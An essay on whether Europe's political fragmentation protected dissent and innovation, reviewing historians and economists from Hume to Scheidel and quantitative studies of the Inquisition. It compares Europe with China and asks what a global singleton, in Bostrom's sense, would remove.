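# Europe's political division as a safeguard against lock-in, and what a global singleton would lose

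## The claim that a divided Europe protected new ideas

Political fragmentation is the division of a region among several independent states. Europe has been divided this way since the western Roman Empire fell, and many historians and economists think this helps explain why it became inventive and later rich. They argue that rulers and churches could stamp out an idea only in their own territory, so the idea, or the person who had it, could survive in a neighboring state.

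Galileo's case illustrates how Europe's political division could protect new ideas. The Roman Inquisition condemned him in 1633 for defending the motion of the earth, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest. But Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, writes in a VoxEU column that smugglers took his banned works out of Italy to Protestant cities. Printers in Strasbourg reissued the *Dialogo* in 1635, and printers in Leiden published the *Discorsi* in 1638.

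This history interests writers on the long-term future because a future world order might leave dissenters no foreign printer to turn to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an order a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI could all qualify. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable". That would be an extreme case of lock-in, an event after which some feature of the future, such as which values hold power, is far less open than before. If Europe's borders did protect dissent, a singleton would remove that protection, possibly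 permanently.

### The thesis from Hume to Scheidel

Hume (1742) argued in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* that nothing favours learning more than a number of neighbouring, independent states connected by commerce and policy. He thought it obvious that such neighbours would try to outdo one another, but he mainly stressed that small territories put a stop to both power and authority.

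Hume argued that a large government can oppress one distant province at a time, while the other provinces hear nothing of it or are afraid to move first. In a small state, everybody hears at once. He thought borders also limit authority, by which he meant the hold that a great reputation has over people who have stopped checking, because rival nations are too jealous of one another to accept each other's opinions lightly. Descartes's philosophy swept France in the late seventeenth century, and foreigners found its weak points. Newton's severest examiners were also foreigners. So on Hume's view, a large, unified culture could stagnate without censorship because everyone deferred to the same teacher. Later versions of the thesis, which concentrate on persecution, tend to leave this out. Hume also did not think division was enough, because he held that the arts and sciences could first arise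 only under a free government.

Edward Gibbon argued that Europe was safer for having many governments. In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* (1781), he wrote that under Rome the happiness of a hundred million people had depended on the merit of one or two men, who might be children. The Europe of his own day had twelve kingdoms, three republics and many smaller states, so one state might have a gifted ruler while another had a fool. A conqueror from the steppe would have to beat the Russians, Germans, French and British in turn, and if he still reached the Atlantic, ten thousand ships would carry the remains of civilised society to America. Elsewhere in his history, in a passage quoted in Mokyr's *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005), Gibbon wrote that a modern tyrant's victim could easily obtain "a secure refuge" abroad, whereas a Roman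 exile could not, because the empire "filled the world".

Gibbon was too optimistic about Europe's wars when he described them as "temperate and undecisive contests". As Mokyr remarks, the phrase hardly fits the French religious wars of 1572–1598 or the German ones of 1618–1648.

The modern version owes most to the economic historian Eric Jones, who called Europe's lasting set of rivals the "states system" in *The European Miracle* (1981). In the summary of the book by the blogger Lorenzo (2009), the system was competitive enough to make rulers work to attract skills and capital, and stable enough for institutions to learn from experience. It also sat within a region of shared culture, so small states kept the advantages of a large market. Geography sustained the system. Europe's good farming districts were scattered and separated by mountains and water, and none was naturally dominant, but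 goods and people could still move along coasts and rivers. Jones counted about 1,000 polities in the fourteenth century, 500 at the start of the sixteenth and 25 by 1900, so the word "fragmentation" covers very different degrees of division. His rulers did not have to be benevolent, and he wrote that "the results were out of all proportion to the motives". They offered justice and confiscated less because the people they needed could go elsewhere.

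Mokyr, whose book *A Culture of Growth* (2016) applies the thesis to intellectual life, disagrees with Jones about what the competition achieved. Jones and the economist Douglass North had emphasised the limits that rivalry placed on taxation. Mokyr finds this hard to reconcile with Britain, which was among the most successful economies and also among the most heavily taxed, and most of the taxes paid for wars that fragmentation had produced. He emphasises instead the limits on "coercion bias", which he defines in a passage quoted in *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (Bray, 2017) as the ability of powerful people with a stake in the status quo to suppress innovation and persecute those who deviate. Censorship in Europe would have worked only if all the authorities had acted together against the same ideas, and they could not agree on which ideas to suppress. Mokyr calls this a "coordination failure"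 in the suppression of innovation. Even the Catholic side was split. In the 1550s Pope Paul IV alienated the Habsburgs, the main Catholic power, and denounced Cardinal Reginald Pole, who led the Catholic reaction in England, as a heretic.

This account is attractive because it does not require any state to be tolerant, only that countries shelter each other's heretics. Even the reformer Philipp Melanchthon, who had rebelled against Rome, wanted wise rulers to curb people like Copernicus. Hobbes left England and Grotius left the Netherlands, both for refuge in Paris, while Descartes left France and lived for many years in the Netherlands.

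In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel asks why Europe was divided at all. Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's population, and no later power got beyond about 20 percent. Elsewhere, above all in China, large empires kept coming back. Scheidel examines seven junctures at which a new Rome might have formed, from the East Roman reconquests of the sixth century, through the Arab, Frankish, German and Mongol advances and the Habsburg and Ottoman policies of the sixteenth century, to the French bids from Louis XIV to Napoleon. He finds no small, plausible change to events at any of them that would have produced a dominant empire. The more immediate causes, in his view, were fiscal arrangements, the character of the regimes that conquered Roman territory, systems of belief, and the division of different kinds of power among different groups. He considers geography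 the underlying cause. In his comparison, exposure to the Eurasian steppe was a crucial influence on where large empires formed, and conditions in western Europe differed profoundly from those in China.

Scheidel concludes from this that the lasting absence of empire was "the single most important precondition" for modern economic growth. He argues that this holds whichever explanation one prefers for the Great Divergence, the process by which north-western Europe pulled ahead of China and other regions in income and technology. Colonial trade, a scientific culture or constant war could each have been the decisive factor, but in his view all of them depended on the absence of a Roman-style empire. Because he claims that this absence was necessary for growth, not that it was sufficient, the fact that other divided regions stayed poor does not refute him.

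Scheidel describes European division as robust for well over a thousand years, which seems to conflict with Mokyr's statement in the VoxEU column that fairly minor changes might have let conservative forces prevail. Both could be right, since Europe may have been almost certain to stay divided and still have been lucky in how its thinkers used the division. Scheidel and Mokyr also differ over what needs explaining. Mokyr (2018) prefers the phrase "Great Enrichment", which describes the worldwide rise in living standards after 1800, to a term that describes only the gap between regions.

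### How division might protect an idea

These writers tend to treat several mechanisms as one. Four are worth separating because each has its own steps and could fail while the others still worked.

Exit means leaving one authority's territory, in person or by sending a manuscript abroad. When an authority bans a book or threatens its author, the author or the text can cross a border to a place where officials hold a different orthodoxy or have no interest in enforcing their neighbour's. The work is published there, and smugglers carry copies back. Helvétius's *De l'Esprit* roughly followed this pattern. The Sorbonne condemned the book in 1758, its author spent time in England and Potsdam, and by 1765 he was back in France and in favour. Sometimes a border helped even when nobody crossed it. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on the title page of the *Tractatus* to mislead the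 censors. The possibility of exit also matters to people who never use it, because it makes having a dangerous idea less risky. Mokyr cautions, however, that most scholars who moved were looking for teachers, colleagues or a salary, so a count of their journeys would overstate how many were fleeing persecution.

Thinkers needed income as well as safety, and most in this period lived on patronage. Princes competed to employ them because they wanted learned advisers and the prestige of having famous people at court. Where there are many courts, a scholar refused by one can try another, and can bargain with each by pointing to the rest. The French crown supported the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens, and Descartes ended up with a patron in Sweden. Bateman (2016), in a review of Mokyr's book, draws out a useful side effect. Courts competed for scholars with reputations, which could be built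 only by publishing, so patronage rewarded people for exposing their findings to criticism from rivals.

A third process puts pressure on the ruler. If a king represses his merchants and scholars, or neglects the kingdom's development, trade suffers, skilled people leave, tax revenue falls, and the kingdom grows weak beside its neighbours. The king then either changes course or risks defeat. In a 1784 passage that Mokyr quotes beside Hume's, Immanuel Kant argued that no state could slacken in its internal development without losing influence over the others, so even selfish rulers would find themselves conceding liberty. Mokyr's standard examples are Peter the Great's reforms and the American alarm at the Soviet Sputnik satellite in 1957. Political scientists have also applied the idea to later periods. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that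 countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion.

This seems the least dependable of the four protections for dissent, because a frightened ruler wants strength, which can come from tighter control. Heller, in *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, warns that the same competition could have turned European states into centralised autocracies like those of China's ancient Warring States. In Heller's account, the division of power within each state generally prevented this, as monarchs had lost much of their control over material resources and their own subordinates. Scheidel's term "polycentrism" covers the division of power both among states and within them. If divisions within states provided much of the protection, Europe's division into many states is not sufficient evidence that dissenters were safe.

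Copying spreads ideas without any threat. When states try different laws, machines or doctrines, their neighbours can see the results and adopt what works without repeating the failed experiments. Governments of the time sponsored the transfer of techniques from more advanced countries and recruited foreign craftsmen, and England gained from successive waves of émigrés who brought skills and capital. Copying can also rescue a society that has gone wrong, because its inhabitants can see a better arrangement that already exists elsewhere. But the more thoroughly states imitate one another, the less variety remains to learn from. Bostrom lists emigration, competition from other states, technology from abroad and the example of more flourishing societies as correctives that a bad singleton would lack, and these are close to the ones that operated in Europe.

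### An audience larger than any state

India, the Middle East and above all Africa spent long periods split among many rulers without a take-off comparable to Europe's. Mokyr answers this objection with an argument about market size. Writing a treatise on astronomy takes about the same effort whether fifty people read it or five thousand. If an author's readership ends at a political border, division protects the author but also removes most of the reason to write. Matthew Boulton applied the same reasoning to steam engines in 1769, when he told James Watt that it was not worth his while to make them for three counties only, but well worth it to make them for all the world.

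Europe escaped the dilemma because its thinkers shared a public that no ruler governed, the Republic of Letters. This network of scholars corresponded and published across borders between about 1500 and 1800. They had Latin as a common language and had inherited from the medieval Church a habit of moving between countries. Printing and better postal services made the network fast. The schools of Europe first condemned the English physician William Harvey's theory of the circulation of the blood, but eventually accepted it. The French sociologist Jean Baechler had already described the general condition as political fragmentation within cultural cohesion. In his 2005 paper, Mokyr restates it in economic terms, arguing that ideas should have a market far bigger than "the unit of control". A single empire fails this test because it lacks competition, and a world of isolated states fails it because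 no discovery would find enough users.

The phrase "market for ideas" is a metaphor, and Mokyr acknowledges that prices in this market are poorly defined and that people who take up an idea rarely pay the person who had it. Mokyr (2007), in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, proposes three criteria for judging how well such a market works. Participants should tend towards agreement as evidence comes in, they should preserve what earlier generations found out, and every belief should remain open to challenge, because otherwise preserved knowledge becomes orthodoxy. Borders help mainly with the third criterion, while scholars needed connections across borders to reach agreement and preserve knowledge.

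Mokyr came back to the subject in his Nobel lecture of 8 December 2025. Mokyr (2025), in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, named four conditions that matter above all for generating new useful knowledge:

- incentives for the most able potential inventors and thinkers, with no threat to them for being contrarian or eccentric;
- a competitive and open market for ideas, decentralised on both sides, in which no single entity has too much "market power";
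- freedom for creative people to move to wherever they can be most productive;
- a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent.

He said that early modern Europe increasingly met these conditions between 1450 and 1750. A singleton would most obviously affect the market for ideas and freedom of movement, though Bostrom allows that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it.

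In the lecture, Mokyr listed fragmentation among his "sources of concern" and said the world is still politically divided and becoming more so. Competition between nations has helped science and technology, he said, but it is a "knife-edge problem" that can end in disasters such as August 1914. By his count, Europe had only 60 to 70 years between 1500 and 2000 without a major conflict, which he defined as one that killed more than a thousand people a year. In the earlier VoxEU column, he reported an apparent consensus that the benefits of the states system exceeded its costs in the very long run. That assessment covers wars from which Europe recovered, so it offers less reassurance about a war from which nobody would recover.

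## Scientists and the Inquisition: did borders let dissent survive?

The Counter-Reformation, the Catholic Church's response to Protestantism, is the closest European history comes to a test of whether borders protected dissent. The Church tried to control what people read and taught in many states, but it could enforce its rules in only some of them. If borders did protect dissent, science should have suffered more in the states where the Church could enforce its rules, and scientists there should have been able to save their work by leaving.

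Pope Paul III set up the Roman Inquisition in July 1542, with a central body and a network of local tribunals. Rome issued its first formal Index of Prohibited Books in 1559. That same year the Spanish crown, whose own Inquisition dated from 1478, forbade Castilians to study at foreign universities, and in 1568 it extended the ban to Aragon. These measures targeted Protestant heresy more than science. But a papal bull of 1513 had already barred philosophers from claiming as true what theologians held to be false, and inquisitors applied this rule to scientists too.

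Italy's division into a dozen or so states protected heretics less than a simple version of the thesis would predict, because the Inquisition came to work on both sides of most borders. Outside the Papal States it needed the consent of local rulers, and Venice bargained for a share in running it. But as Dewitte, Drago and colleagues (2023) recount in *Science under Inquisition*, these rulers relied on the Church for their legitimacy, and by the end of the sixteenth century almost all of them had let the tribunals in. In 1567 the Inquisition had the Florentine nobleman Pietro Carnesecchi executed despite his connections with Duke Cosimo de' Medici. Niccolò Buccella, a surgeon who dissected corpses with his students at Padua, had to leave Italy after the Inquisition threatened to arrest him in 1571. He ended up in Poland, where he became the king's doctor.

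### How much science Italy lost

Dewitte and colleagues tried to measure the Inquisition's effect on people like Buccella. They used an index of biographies to identify 11,550 notables (people well known enough to have an entry) born in Europe between 1454 and 1618. They left out territories under the Spanish Inquisition and defined "scientist" broadly enough to include physicians, engineers and architects. Among notables born before 1522, 17.8 percent of those born in Italian states that the Roman Inquisition later reached became scientists, against 13.7 percent of those born elsewhere. Among notables born later, the share fell to 10.7 percent in the Italian states, where they were still choosing a career when the Inquisition arrived or grew up under it, and to 11.2 percent elsewhere.

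Comparing the two declines directly would be misleading, because a scientist who fled Padua might train students in Basel or Krakow, which would change the comparison group too. The researchers therefore built a structural model of how a talented person chooses a career and a home, and looked for the parameter values that best fitted the biographies. In the model, people choose between science and other work by the age of 20, then decide where to live, with longer moves being harder. Scientists who live under the Inquisition face an expected penalty, which the researchers call deterrence. Those who grew up under it also bear a social stigma. Moving away removes the penalty but not the stigma, which lets the researchers tell the two apart. Young people learn from the scientists around them, so a place that loses scientists in one generation trains fewer in the next.

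Deterrence and the loss of teachers explained the decline. The Inquisition's presence in a state lowered the probability that a scientist would live there by 11 percentage points. Since moving was costly, the threat also put some people off science altogether. The loss of teachers mattered because a young notable who was certain to meet a scientist was 13 percentage points more likely to become one than a young notable who had no chance of meeting one. Stigma had no detectable effect in Italy, but an effect appeared when the researchers added the Spanish territories, where inquisitors had been at work for about 60 years longer.

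In this 2023 version of the study, the researchers then removed the Inquisition from the model and estimated that 13.9 percent of later Italian notables would have become scientists, compared with 10.6 percent with the Inquisition in place, a loss of about 24 percent. In the first version, Dewitte, Drago and colleagues (2022) estimated that the share would have stayed at 16 percent instead of dropping to 12, which is roughly the same proportional loss. Stigma had a small but significant effect in the 2022 version and none in the 2023 baseline.

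Data on famous people can mislead. The researchers began with 107,052 individuals and dropped 82 percent of them because the index lacked a place of birth or death. The Inquisition also partly influenced who became famous. Suppose that 50 of 100 talented Italians would have become scientists, and that the Inquisition deters ten of them. If those ten become famous poets, the measured share of scientists falls from 50 to 40 percent. If they never become famous, they are missing from the data, and the share falls only to 44 percent. The researchers conclude that this problem, if anything, makes them underestimate the effect. The Counter-Reformation may also have made scientists look rarer by making theologians more famous, but dropping theologians from the sample hardly changed the estimates.

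These checks help with counting careers but less with judging whether dissent survived, because a thinker whose work the authorities suppressed completely would leave no biography to count.

### What leaving could not save

In the 2023 version's model, the Roman Inquisition reduced the share of scientists even in the rest of Europe, which received Italy's refugees. Without the Inquisition, scientists would have made up 12.2 percent of the notables who ended their careers outside its territory, compared with 11.3 percent with it. The refugees brought their skills with them, but some of the Italians the Inquisition kept out of science would otherwise have become scientists and moved abroad in the ordinary course of a career. The loss of these emigrants outweighed the gain in refugees.

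This result seems plausible but far from settled. The difference is less than one percentage point, and it comes from a simulation that holds wages and the total number of notables fixed. In the 2022 version, Dewitte and colleagues had taken it for granted that the rest of Europe gained.

If it is right, there is a limit to how much escape across a border can help. Buccella could go to Poland, but that did nothing for a student in Padua who saw what had happened to him and chose law. The threat could even affect people who had already left the Inquisition's territory. René Descartes was living safely in the Dutch Republic when he heard of Galileo's condemnation, and he came close to burning his papers.

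Borders may still have helped. Dewitte and colleagues compare the Europe that existed with one that had no Roman Inquisition. Measuring the value of borders would require comparing the real Europe with one in which the Inquisition operated everywhere. By the logic of their model, the loss would have been greater there, since no scientist could have avoided the penalty by moving.

Research on publishing also suggests that much of the damage happened among people who stayed. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) studied Italian academics between 1400 and 1750 in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*. They estimate that censorship reduced average log publications per scholar by 34 percent, and that about half of this came from talented people moving into work the Church found acceptable. They attribute a further 9 percent to economic troubles.

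Matías Cabello, an economist at the University of Halle-Wittenberg, plays down emigration further in *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth* (2024). He finds that many scientists left Catholic territory but that their departure had a negligible effect on later science. This conflicts only partly with the importance that Dewitte and colleagues attach to lost teachers, because in their model a region also loses teachers when people decide not to become scientists.

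### Persecution worked where authorities could coordinate

Cabello's main evidence is a comparison of 649 western European cities. He uses Wikidata biographies to measure how the number of notable scientists per inhabitant changed in each city between the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries and the seventeenth. Growth was 59 log points lower in Catholic-ruled cities, which left them with about 45 percent fewer scientists than if they had kept pace with the others. Because this gap could reflect many other differences between Catholics and Protestants, he also compares nearby Catholic cities with one another, and finds that those that hosted an inquisitorial tribunal fell behind by about 30 percent.

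The Low Countries provide a cleaner comparison. The revolt against Spain began in the southern towns in 1566, and Protestants were at least as strong there as in the north. But the Spanish armies came up from Italy, and the north had better natural defences, so Spain recovered the south and lost the north. The new border divided people who had shared a language and much of their culture. More scientists were born in Antwerp than anywhere else in the region in the sixteenth century, but only a modest number were born there in the seventeenth. Across the 75 cities near the border, Spanish rule was associated with roughly 40 percent fewer scientists per head. Some of that gap probably reflects families who fled north, since the comparison counts them both as a loss to the south and as a gain to the north.

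Many historians reject the idea that the Counter-Reformation damaged science as a relic of the "Black Legend", the anti-Spanish and anti-Catholic propaganda of the period. Jesuits taught Descartes and produced respected scholars of their own. Henry Kamen, a historian of Spain, maintains that the Inquisition was never able to dictate the country's cultural development. Cabello accepts that direct clashes like Galileo's were rare. He thinks the harm was mostly a side effect of keeping Protestant ideas out, because censors banned scientific books along with heretical ones, fewer students went abroad, and Catholic teachers could not safely question Aristotle or Ptolemy. The timing supports him, since science declined at different dates in different places, roughly as the controls arrived. But governments often introduced several controls at once, so his data cannot cleanly show which ones mattered.

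Protestants could be just as intolerant. In Cabello's comparison, cities where Calvinists made up more than 80 percent of the population had about 25 percent fewer scientists than otherwise similar cities. Protestant cities with a Catholic minority of 10 to 50 percent had about 20 percent more. He thinks pluralism helped mainly because it made repression harder, and less because mixing cultures was stimulating. Catholic France seems to fit the pattern, as it tolerated Protestants for most of the seventeenth century and did better in science than its Catholic neighbours.

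Cabello concludes that Protestants did less damage than Catholics because they lacked unity and coordination. He thinks modern science might not have arisen at all if Luther or Calvin had been able to control philosophical debate as they wished. That second claim is speculative, but the evidence on Calvinist cities supports Mokyr's argument that Europe's thinkers benefited more from a failure to coordinate repression than from tolerance. His argument also helps explain Italy, where rulers cooperated against heresy despite being divided on almost everything else.

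### Division across the wider region

A single episode might be unusual, so it helps to look at a longer period. Cabello (2026), in *Divided into progress!*, a talk to the American economists' annual meeting in January 2026, followed European cities by decade from 1100 to 1900. He measures political fragmentation by drawing a circle around each city with a radius of between 100 and 500 kilometres. He squares each state's share within the circle, adds up the squares and subtracts the total from one:

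fragmentation = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first state's share, s₂ is the second's, and so on. A circle under one ruler scores 0, and a circle split equally among four states scores 0.75.

Cabello then tests whether political division predicts the number of intellectuals and artists per inhabitant in a city. He controls for the city's previous record, size, location, language and country, and for the number and population of the cities around it. Division across the wider region predicts more intellectuals and artists per inhabitant, but division in the immediate neighbourhood does not. The result holds when he leaves out Italy. Cities in divided regions grew more creative in times of religious peace and declined less in times of conflict.

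One reason he gives is that nearby states offered refuge. Many Jews born in Italy, for example, moved to another Italian state and did not need to leave the peninsula. Italy's internal borders could help people whom its rulers disagreed about, but did little for those, such as heretics, whom all the rulers were prepared to hand over.

His other reason, unrelated to persecution, is that division encouraged the founding of universities. Rulers founded them to train their own officials and gain prestige, and between 1378 and 1417 rival popes encouraged new ones to win academic support. Within a single state, an established university could try to keep competitors out, as Paris did when it opposed new foundations at Caen and Bourges. Cabello finds that the benefits of division lasted even after states merged, and suggests this was because the universities and religious minorities remained.

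These findings are correlations, so something else about the divided regions might have made them creative. To get closer to a cause, Cabello uses the Habsburg inheritance. Through a series of unexpected inheritances, Charles V came to rule Spain, the Low Countries and much else in the early sixteenth century. By about 1600 his Spanish successors ruled nearly 45 percent of western Europe's urban population. Europe's political concentration therefore rose sharply for reasons that had little to do with how creative its cities were, and creativity then slowed.

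The accident makes it less likely that declining creativity caused the concentration of power. But it does not isolate the effect of concentration, because the same family became the chief military and financial sponsor of the Counter-Reformation. Cabello himself attributes the slowdown to religious conflict. Charles's claim to his titles rested largely on a united Catholic Church, so he had strong reasons to enforce orthodoxy. The episode is better evidence of what happens when a very powerful ruler has a stake in suppressing ideas than of the effect of large states in general.

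### Borders also kept people apart

Even if borders gave talented people somewhere to escape to, they seem to have reduced those people's mobility overall. In *Political fragmentation and the spatial allocation of human capital*, Delabastita, Hoste and Maes (2026) traced the movements of notables, mainly academics, artists, clergy, inventors and merchants, between European regions from 1500 to 1800 by comparing where each person was born and died. After allowing for distance, population and the lasting characteristics of each region, they report that migration was on average 172 percent higher between two regions of the same realm than between regions of different realms. (The coefficient they print, 1.04, would imply about 183 percent.) The difference grew from 144 percent in the sixteenth century to about 200 percent in the eighteenth.

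Regions of the same realm might also have shared a language or old trading links. So the researchers compared pairs of regions that came under one ruler when borders moved with similar pairs that stayed apart. Migration had followed the same trend in both groups beforehand. After unification, migration between the united regions rose by a little over 40 percent within 50 years and by about 90 percent after a century. (Their introduction gives the first figure for 50 years, but their detailed results show a 43 percent rise after only 25.) These figures are good evidence that borders hindered migration, but they do not show how much total migration in Europe would have risen under a single ruler, because some of these people might otherwise have moved somewhere else.

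Hindering this movement probably did harm. Delabastita and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent larger stock of such notables raised a region's urban growth by about 2 percent. They found no such effect for nobles, soldiers and statesmen, which suggests that the growth came from the useful knowledge people brought with them.

Places of birth and death don't show where someone lived in between. The painter Gillis van Coninxloo left Antwerp for Frankenthal in Germany, where he became a leading member of a school of émigré artists, and then moved to Amsterdam in 1595, but the database misses Frankenthal. Collections of famous people also differ greatly in how much movement they show. In the biographies that Cabello uses, the typical sixteenth-century intellectual died in the city of his birth. In those that Dewitte and colleagues use, about 55 percent of the notables born before the 1520s died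 outside the state where they were born.

The findings on migration are compatible with the argument about refuge, because the two mostly concern different people. A change of jurisdiction was an obstacle for a scholar looking for a better post, who might well stay at home, but it was the reason to leave for someone the Inquisition wanted to arrest. Refugees could be few enough to have little effect on the average flow and still include people whose ideas mattered a great deal. It is also unsurprising that Cabello finds division across a wide region more important than division close to home, since the average move in the data of Delabastita and colleagues was between 350 and 375 kilometres.

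Division therefore worked somewhat like insurance. Europe lost by it continually, because some teachers and craftsmen never went where they would have been most useful, and benefited when an authority turned on its own thinkers and they could take refuge elsewhere. Nobody has yet measured the loss and the benefit on a common scale, since Delabastita and colleagues count journeys, while the benefit depends on what a few of the travellers went on to do. The Republic of Letters must have reduced the loss, because a letter or a book could cross a border that its author did not.

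Antwerp experienced both effects. When Spain captured the city in 1585, much of its economic and cultural elite moved north to the Dutch provinces, continuing an exodus that had begun earlier in the war. The border gave these merchants and painters somewhere to go. But once it hardened, it made later generations less likely to follow, and the movement of notables from Antwerp to the north fell sharply.

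## China and Europe compared: was division the cause, and what did it cost?

Evidence from inside Europe cannot show whether division would have had the same effects elsewhere. China offers a comparison because it had long periods of both unity and division, and its most famous philosophers lived during a period of division. From about the sixth century BC, the authority of the Zhou kings crumbled and their vassals became independent rulers, who fought one another until the state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC. Historians call the later part of this era the Warring States period.

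The same centuries produced the Hundred Schools of Thought, which included the Confucians and Daoists as well as the Mohists, who taught impartial concern for everyone, and the Legalists, who wanted a strong state and harsh punishments. The thinkers moved among the states much as European scholars later moved among courts. Confucius left his home state of Lu to look for an enlightened ruler, according to W. W. Norton's *Socrates and Confucius*. The essay *Selling Sagehood* says that the rulers' demand for talented men broke the old aristocracy's hold on office, and that thinkers assumed anyone with useful ideas deserved a patron. Pines (2024), in *Serving All-under-Heaven*, calls these thinkers "cosmopolitan intellectuals", although the states around them were consolidating into large, separate territories.

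The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill uses this period in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to illustrate how a culture can start out open to change and later become rigid. He compares the China of the Hundred Schools to molten glass, which could have taken many shapes, and says that by the Song dynasty (960–1279) the glass had set. He thinks the whole world is now in a similarly open period, with many moral views competing and none yet dominant.

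Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, replies that MacAskill overlooks the politics of the Hundred Schools era, which was also the era of the Warring States. Machiavelli's Italy, he adds, was likewise intellectually fertile, politically divided and constantly at war. "The absence of empire is beneficial to value pluralism," he writes. He complains that MacAskill treats technology as what locks values in and shows little interest in the institutions that prevent empire and keep a culture diverse.

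Schliesser concedes that pluralism can have other sources. Max Weber traced it to an advanced division of labour, and Plato and al-Farabi to the variety of human passions that flourish in democracies, where people speak freely and do not all receive the same education. A society might therefore have many competing values without permanent war. Similarly, MacAskill told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *Will MacAskill* that a liberal constitution can bind a country in some respects and still leave room for different ways of life.

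The Chinese chronology supports Schliesser only loosely. The Qin burned books and executed scholars after unifying the country, but What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* follow modern historians in doubting that they wiped out Confucian influence. That story comes from a writer under the next dynasty who had reason to discredit the Qin. The Qin fell after 15 years, and the early Han court mixed Daoist, Legalist and Confucian ideas. Confucians rose to power only under Emperor Xuan, about 150 years after unification. Empire made an official orthodoxy possible, but it did not determine which one would prevail or when.

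The thinkers of the Hundred Schools also did not generally value the division that protected them. A Mohist text quoted in the same notes praises an ancient order in which "the emperor could unify the standards in the empire". Variety survived whether or not anyone wanted it, as in Mokyr's account of Europe.

### Columbus and the Ming fleets

The best-known comparison between China and Europe concerns ocean voyages. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven great fleets for the Ming emperors, some of which reached East Africa. The court then ended the voyages, and China had no other ruler who could resume them. Columbus, by contrast, could seek support from several rulers. The king of Portugal turned him down in the 1480s, and Columbus's brother sought backing in England and France. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain agreed in 1492, after their advisers had recommended against the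 plan.

Historians accept these facts, but the popular conclusion that China foolishly threw away a lead is doubtful. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Scheidel's book, Koyama (2021) reports Scheidel's view that the Ming voyages were "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". The court launched them at enormous expense for prestige, got no material benefit, and stopped when its politics changed. Stopping was defensible. Private Chinese merchants also kept trading overseas, often illegally, so the end of state expeditions did not end Chinese seafaring.

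Columbus's critics were right that Asia lay much farther west than he believed, and he survived only because he ran into a continent that neither side knew about. Spain was no better a judge than Portugal. Division gave proposals like his more chances to find a backer, which is valuable when even experts cannot tell which unlikely projects will succeed.

Historians disagree more about what the contrast explains. Some argue that China had the ships, as Zheng He's fleets showed, and that Europe reached America first because the Atlantic is narrower than the Pacific. Scheidel replies that by the late fifteenth century a longer crossing would not have deterred European sailors. In his view, rivalry gave states a reason to send men and ships abroad, and independent trading cities such as Genoa supplied the skills. His explanation is plausible but hard to test with only one case.

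### Why China kept reuniting

China was less united, and Europe less divided, than the usual contrast implies. In *The Great Escape*, another review of Scheidel, Turchin (2020) points to the Carolingian and Napoleonic empires in Europe and to three centuries of Chinese disunity after the Han. The difference is still large. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) calculate that a single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the 1,800 years after AD 0. Fewer than 80 states ruled all or part of China over those 1,800 years, while Europe had 114 states in 1300 alone.

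Ko and colleagues attribute the difference to where invaders came from. Mountains, rainforest and sea protected China on three sides, but the Eurasian steppe to the north was home to mounted nomads whom settled armies could rarely destroy. Europe faced weaker attacks from more directions, by Vikings from the north, Arabs and Berbers from the south, and Magyars and others from the east.

Their model treats a continent as a line of length 1, with taxpayers spread evenly along it. Invaders may arrive at one end or at both, and they do less damage the farther inland they get. Each ruler chooses a capital and an army of strength M. The army costs θM², where θ is a constant, so an army twice as strong costs four times as much. It also weakens with the distance t from the capital:

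strength at distance t = M − βt²

Here β measures how hard it is to project force, which was very hard before modern transport. Rulers want as much revenue as possible after paying for the army, but they face a revolution if they leave too much of the population unprotected.

If invaders threaten only one end of a continent split between two states, the exposed state must hold them off with half the continent's revenue while also guarding against its neighbour. If the threat is severe enough, its costs will exceed its revenue. A single empire could station the same army there and fund it with taxes from the whole continent, so it can survive an invasion that would ruin the exposed state.

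With threats at both ends, the advantage can shift from the empire to two smaller states. An empire with its capital in the middle is half the line's length from each frontier, so its army loses β/4 of its strength on the way. Two states with capitals a quarter of the way in from each end would each lose only β/16 on the way to their own frontier. When β is large, the empire has to spend heavily to hold both frontiers, and the two states can hold them for less in total.

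Chinese history gives the model some support. Using records from 220 BC to 1839, Ko and colleagues find that each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance of unification in the long run. The chance fell slightly in the decade of the attack itself, because invasions also broke states up. They could not repeat the test for Europe because they had only one count of European states per century. They also admit that their model does not explain why the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when outside threats had eased. They suggest that by then the Church and the independent cities, which had grown strong without an empire, were keeping Europe divided.

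Turchin also thinks the steppe was decisive, and notes that all but one of China's unifications started in the north or northwest. He rejects the older theory that mountains and jagged coasts divided Europe. China is more mountainous than Europe, with a third of its land above 1,000 metres compared with 6 percent of Europe's, according to figures Koyama cites. Koyama defends a version of the older theory in which division depends on whether barriers cut through good farmland. A simulation he helped build on that principle produces a united China and a divided Europe. Turchin objects that only one of the simulation's 49 centres of unification lay near Xi'an, where real unifications most often began.

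If the steppe explanation is right, Europe's inventiveness did not cause its division. But distance from the steppe would then have given western Europe both its many states and its relative safety from devastating invasion, and that safety might have produced much of the benefit that historians attribute to division.

### Steady growth and sudden collapse

In Ko and colleagues' model, an empire needs no army when no outsider threatens, while rival states still arm against one another. The empire can therefore tax less, and its population grows faster. But it protects only as many people as it must to avoid revolt. Because rival states have already armed against each other, they usually protect more of the continent when invaders arrive.

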